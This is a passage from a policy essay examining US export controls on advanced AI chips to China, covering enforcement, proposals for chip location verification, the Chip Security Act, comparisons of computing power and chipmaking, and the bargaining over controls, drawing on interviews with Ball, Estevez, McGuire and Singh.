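Ruiz asked Ball how the US could sell China a fixed number of chips if buyers in Malaysia could pass more along. Ball replied that the AI Action Plan said the government should enforce the controls "evenly and robustly" everywhere, but took no position on what the controls should be. Enforcement requires knowing who is breaking the law and where, so the plan calls for closer work between BIS and the intelligence agencies. Ball said it "boggles the mind" how much useful information they could be sharing but weren't.

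This is probably the cheapest of the remedies, since the agencies already collect the information. But Ball also told Ruiz that he had barely worked with the agencies and wasn't the person to make them cooperate. Tips are also only useful if agents follow them up, and each agent already has 19 leads. The plan also recommends more checks in countries with a high risk of diversion, particularly those where BIS has no officer, and these would also need staff.

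The plan's most disputed proposal is to explore location verification. One version uses the speed of light, which limits a signal to about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond. A trusted server sends a request to a chip, which returns a digital signature that only that chip can produce. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal's round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China.

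A slow response to the test might mean that the chip is far away or just that the network is busy. A chip that is cut off from the internet won't respond at all, although a few thousand unresponsive chips would be a good reason to send an inspector. The test also can't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't catch a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia.

Owners may also dislike a chip that reports its location, even roughly, to a company or government abroad. Nvidia has argued against building hidden controls into its products because hackers could exploit them. Ball thought some versions probably would create a security weakness, but told Ruiz he wasn't technical enough to know what was feasible. He defended only the plan's statement that the idea is "worth exploring".

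The Chip Security Act would go further by making some form of verification compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

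How strict the law would be depends largely on Commerce, because the bill lets the department choose among several methods. The strictest uses signals from the chip, but inspections and statements from the companies themselves would also count. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticises the House committee's version for requiring only "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest buyer time to move chips around before the inspectors arrived. Inspections would also take the most staff time, and the government is already short of staff abroad.

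Supporters have tried to pass the act as part of the annual defence bill, alongside two other chip bills. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for leaving such provisions out because they would harm the American chip industry. That argument seems to have failed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export control bills. Congress still has to vote on the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House committee's text would then give Commerce up to a year to start requiring the security mechanisms, so exporters might not have to fit them until late 2027.

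## Whether the controls work

Tighter enforcement is only worth the money if the controls achieve something, and their supporters want different things from them. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when the first rules came out, told The Wire China in June 2026 that the aim was to slow the development of AI for China's military. He compared access to the best chips to having better radar. Other supporters want the United States to keep a lead in total computing power, whoever uses it. The controls on chipmaking tools are also meant to stop China from making advanced chips itself. Nvidia wants foreign customers to keep building on American technology, which conflicts with the other aims because it means selling more chips.

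Estevez calls export controls "a time-based tool". He and his colleagues knew the gap with China would not be huge, and they wanted to keep it as large as they could. He says a control no longer has a point once China can make something as good. This standard is realistic but hard to fail, since any remaining gap can count as success.

### Computing power

The controls look most successful when judged by computing power. Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, compared the two countries' output in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, recorded in autumn 2025. He multiplied the quality of each side's chips by the number it could make, because a buyer can link many weaker chips together.

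Huawei's best AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, was slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's H100, launched three years earlier. Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful. Huawei's published plans included nothing better than the 910C until the end of 2027, when Nvidia expected to have a chip with 26 times the performance of Huawei's.

The gap in production is just as large. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and a press report implied about 300,000. Nvidia expected to make 5 million, each five or six times better than Huawei's. By these figures, Nvidia would produce between 80 and 150 times as much computing power as Huawei that year. McGuire calculated that Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Even on generous assumptions about how many would work, that would take 11 million silicon wafers a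 year, compared with TSMC's entire output of about 17 million.

McGuire supports the controls, but he made several assumptions in China's favour, such as that Huawei could link its chips without losing any performance. Estimates for 2026 are similar. Bresnick cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest chips, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) used an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent from IFP, Ruiz's former employer. According to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI Chip Supply Chain Stands in 2026*, China is many years away from making globally competitive AI chips.

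These figures cover only the chips China makes, and it also gets chips from abroad. Smuggling may have added a good deal to its supply. The central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 is not far below what Commerce thought Huawei could make in all of 2025. Estevez told The Wire China that smuggling was "a little drip here, a little drip there", which is a fair description if the comparison is with Nvidia's total output.

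Legal sales could add more. On Statecraft's January 2026 episode, moments after the IFP warning about Hopper sales, either Arnab Datta or Ruiz took a more hopeful view (the transcript doesn't make clear which). The speaker said that the number of Hoppers on offer was not nearly enough to have the effect IFP warned of, and that selling them was better than selling the newer Blackwells in bulk, an idea under discussion before Trump met Xi Jinping in Korea.

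The numbers have grown since then. A House committee says the US approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline of 19 November 2026 listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. That is more than Huawei's reported output for the year. But some of the approved chips may not have been delivered, and some may be weaker ones such as the H20. Grunewald's estimate that only about 40,000 H200s have legally entered mainland China suggests that deliveries can fall far short of approvals. Still, US licensing decisions could now change China's supply of computing power more than anything Huawei does in a year.

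### Chinese chipmaking

Huawei's history is some of the best evidence that the controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. The US then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse. Huawei still had good designers, but it now depended on Chinese factories.

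Those factories lack ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. McGuire thinks this leaves Chinese production stuck at about the 7-nanometre generation, so Huawei, unlike Nvidia, can't improve its chips by packing in more transistors. He says China has learned to make almost everything else for itself, but not these machines, which are the most complicated on earth.

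Chinese chipmaking shows signs of progress. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, planned to use older lithography machines to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and run a pilot line for the next generation, 5 nanometres, according to AI Central. CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discusses reports of a Chinese EUV prototype, and in June 2026 Bloomberg reported that US officials had told ASML they were concerned China might have one of the top chipmaking tools. A prototype is still far from a factory that makes millions of good chips.

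Skilled people account for part of that distance. In Statecraft's 2025 interview *Leninist Technocracy with Grand Opera Characteristics*, Dan Wang, who wrote a book on China as an "engineering state", described "process knowledge", meaning the things workers know that nobody can write down in a blueprint, such as how to store a wafer before it becomes a chip. Wang did not assess the chip controls. A ban on machines slows the building of process knowledge but can't stop it, because engineers also learn by getting more out of old equipment.

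From 1949, the US and its allies coordinated their Cold War export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) conclude from that experience that effective controls are harder to build against China. China is a far bigger customer for Western companies than the Soviet Union was, so allies give up more when they join in. McGuire would answer that chips are a special case, because only a handful of countries make the key tools and fewer governments have to agree. Lind and Mastanduno also mention that equipment shortages at Chinese chipmakers caused severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips.

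Estevez, McGuire and Dean Ball disagree about how many chips to sell, but all three see a strong case for the controls on chipmaking tools. Estevez said he would be very concerned about China making comparable chips if it could get the right equipment.

### Chinese models and the military

The American lead in computing power has not produced an equally large lead in AI. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, although American companies had many times more new computing power. Wang told Ruiz in 2025 that China was doing very well in AI, "which was not my expectation a year ago".

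Critics of the controls take this as evidence against them. The Chatham House comment that Wired-Gov carried in April 2026 argued that restricting hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI further. Estevez would agree, since he never expected the controls to do that. Tarun Chhabra, one of the architects of the controls, goes further in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, saying that China has talented engineers, electricity and capital, so hardware is the one thing holding it back. On this view, a good Chinese model shows how much worse the competition would be without the controls.

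That reply is reasonable, but if a weak Chinese model shows that the controls work and a strong one shows that they are necessary, then model quality can't settle the question. Computing power also affects things that comparing the best models doesn't measure, such as how many customers a company can serve. McGuire thought China's own chips might support one serious AI company at home, with little left over for export. Estevez pointed out that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was using Huawei chips more to run its models than to train them.

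The military aim is the hardest to judge. No public evidence shows what the Chinese armed forces would have built with more chips. They may also need far fewer chips than the commercial market does, and the state could supply them first when chips are scarce. A shortage that badly hurts Chinese cloud companies might therefore have little effect on them. Estevez considered remote access a bigger risk than smuggling. The BIS rule on remote access took effect only on 19 November 2026, according to the Compliance Podcast Network.

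### Keeping buyers on American chips

Ball's idea of selling China a limited number of chips draws on Jensen Huang's argument that a China without its own chip industry could not later flood the world market and drive out American companies. Ball told Statecraft this was "a very reasonable strategy", though the government would have to carry it out carefully.

Ruiz asked whether American companies should have the right to buy those chips first, since they wanted more than Nvidia could supply. Ball liked the idea ("What could be more America First?") but suspected that lawyers would easily find ways around it. He also thought a simpler worldwide licensing rule could keep most AI computing power in the United States and favour American companies for much of the rest. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would presumably benefit from such a rule.

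His proposal to sell chips a fixed percentage better than China's best has a practical problem. McGuire told ChinaTalk that this kind of standard gives American chipmakers a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are. Huawei's 910C comes close to the H100 on paper, but McGuire believes it performs quite a bit worse in practice. If he's right, a regulator who relied on Huawei's specifications would let Nvidia sell a much better chip than a regulator who tested the hardware would. Ball's cap on the number of chips would limit the damage from a mistake.

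Daleep Singh rejected the whole argument, telling Ruiz on Statecraft that "lock-in is a myth" because Beijing had already decided to stop using American chips. He cited Document 79, a Chinese order from 2022 that, by his account, requires state-owned companies to remove them by 2027. He said China wants the H200 only until Huawei has a comparable chip, perhaps in late 2027. That date matches McGuire's reading of Huawei's plans. Document 79 is weaker evidence about private companies such as Alibaba, which are among China's biggest buyers of AI chips.

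Beijing's later behaviour mostly supports Singh. It opened a security investigation into the H20 that amounted to an import ban, then kept out the H200 after Washington allowed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice*. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced it was moving to Huawei chips, six days after Huang had warned that this would be "a horrible outcome" for the US. If Chinese companies had turned to Huawei only because they couldn't get Nvidia chips, Beijing would not have needed to keep those chips out.

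But the controls may have helped create that attitude. A government whose supplier has cut off one product after another has good reason not to rely on the next. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive for its own AI technology. American Affairs describes growing pressure on China's toolmakers, both the network around Huawei and the older companies, to get domestic machines into commercial production. It attributes this pressure mainly to competition in AI and the need to replace Nvidia and other American suppliers.

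Estevez replies that China announced its plan for industrial self-sufficiency, Made in China 2025, a decade ago and would have put everything into it with or without the controls. He is probably right about the goal but less clearly right about the speed, because a Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia chips has little commercial reason to help Huawei improve its own. The controls seem likely to have increased demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to produce. So far the effect on production looks larger, judging by Huawei's output.

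Estevez had a weaker answer to the complaint that lost sales in China leave American companies with less to spend on research. He quoted his former boss, Gina Raimondo: "Democracy is good for business." Ball's interview contains a better answer. He expected Nvidia to sell every chip TSMC could make for it over the next couple of years, so it would mostly replace lost Chinese sales with sales elsewhere. That argument would not apply to a toolmaker without enough other buyers to replace its Chinese customers.

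### Trading controls for concessions

Ruiz cited a report that Beijing was pressing hard to end US tariffs and export controls, and asked whether its dislike of them was a good sign. Singh agreed that both hurt China, and said the export controls made it harder for China to raise its productivity. But he didn't think this meant the policy was working, because Beijing still believed it was in the stronger position. It had won some H200 licences in return for soybean purchases, renewed rare earth supplies and a presidential visit.

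Rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, were the important part of this. China processes over 90 per cent of the world's supply, Datta said on the same episode. Wang told Ruiz that carmakers couldn't build cars when China suspended exports in 2025. Singh accepted that getting supplies back was a big gain, but he saw the United States and China as retaliating against each other, and thought the question was which could bear more pain.

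McGuire argued in autumn 2025 that the US had the advantage in any such escalation. That soon looked overconfident, because Washington suspended the affiliates rule as part of its truce with Beijing.

Sources disagree about whether the chip controls provoked China's rare earth restrictions. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* says they did. Estevez told The Wire China that China was responding to tariffs and would have retaliated when the chip rules came out if they had been the reason. He conceded that China had learned the method from watching the United States. His argument is more convincing for the original restrictions than for their expansion in autumn 2025, which came right after the affiliates rule.

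American officials had considered Chinese retaliation, which was on Estevez's checklist, but he said nobody predicted with confidence what China would do. In 2023, speaking of US policy in general, Jason Matheny had complained to Ruiz that the National Security Council had no permanent team to work out how China would respond to an American action. "It might be incredibly valuable for that to exist", he said.

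Estevez would not have sold the H200, but he doesn't rule out bargaining in principle. He said arms control works by trading things that both sides consider essential to their security. But it's unclear how much Beijing valued the H200. The US required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. Shipments also got stuck at customs. According to AI Central, Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China.

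Bargaining can also weaken the controls that remain. Estevez spent much of his time persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own companies for security reasons. Those governments have less reason to keep doing so if the US trades away its own restrictions for soybean sales. Singh wants a written doctrine setting out when and why the government may use such tools.

### The missing comparison

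The effect of the controls depends on how China would have done without them, which nobody can check. In the conversation with Chhabra, ChinaTalk's host Jordan Schneider suggested that SMIC would by now be ahead of Intel. Chhabra agreed that this was the right question and thought the race would be much tighter. Both men support the controls. Huawei's decline after it lost access to TSMC is the closest thing to a before-and-after test, but it involved only one company and a targeted ban that came before the 2022 rules.

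Even what can be observed is hard to interpret. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and tools before new rules arrived, so a model or factory may have succeeded because of equipment bought years ago. McGuire says many of the processors in Huawei's recent chips were made by TSMC and reached Huawei illegally. Outsiders don't know how many SMIC made. If TSMC made most of them, both enforcement and Chinese manufacturing were weaker than they looked.

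Better intelligence would help with some of this. The AI Action Plan asks the intelligence agencies to monitor what China's leading AI companies can do. Ball told Statecraft that this is one of the hardest tasks in the plan to carry out.

The effects may also take years to appear. McGuire expects China's shortage of computing power to get worse with the models of 2028 and 2029, because demand is growing faster than Chinese factories can expand. His forecast assumes that Washington keeps restricting exports of both chips and chipmaking tools, but within a few months Washington had begun to license the H200.
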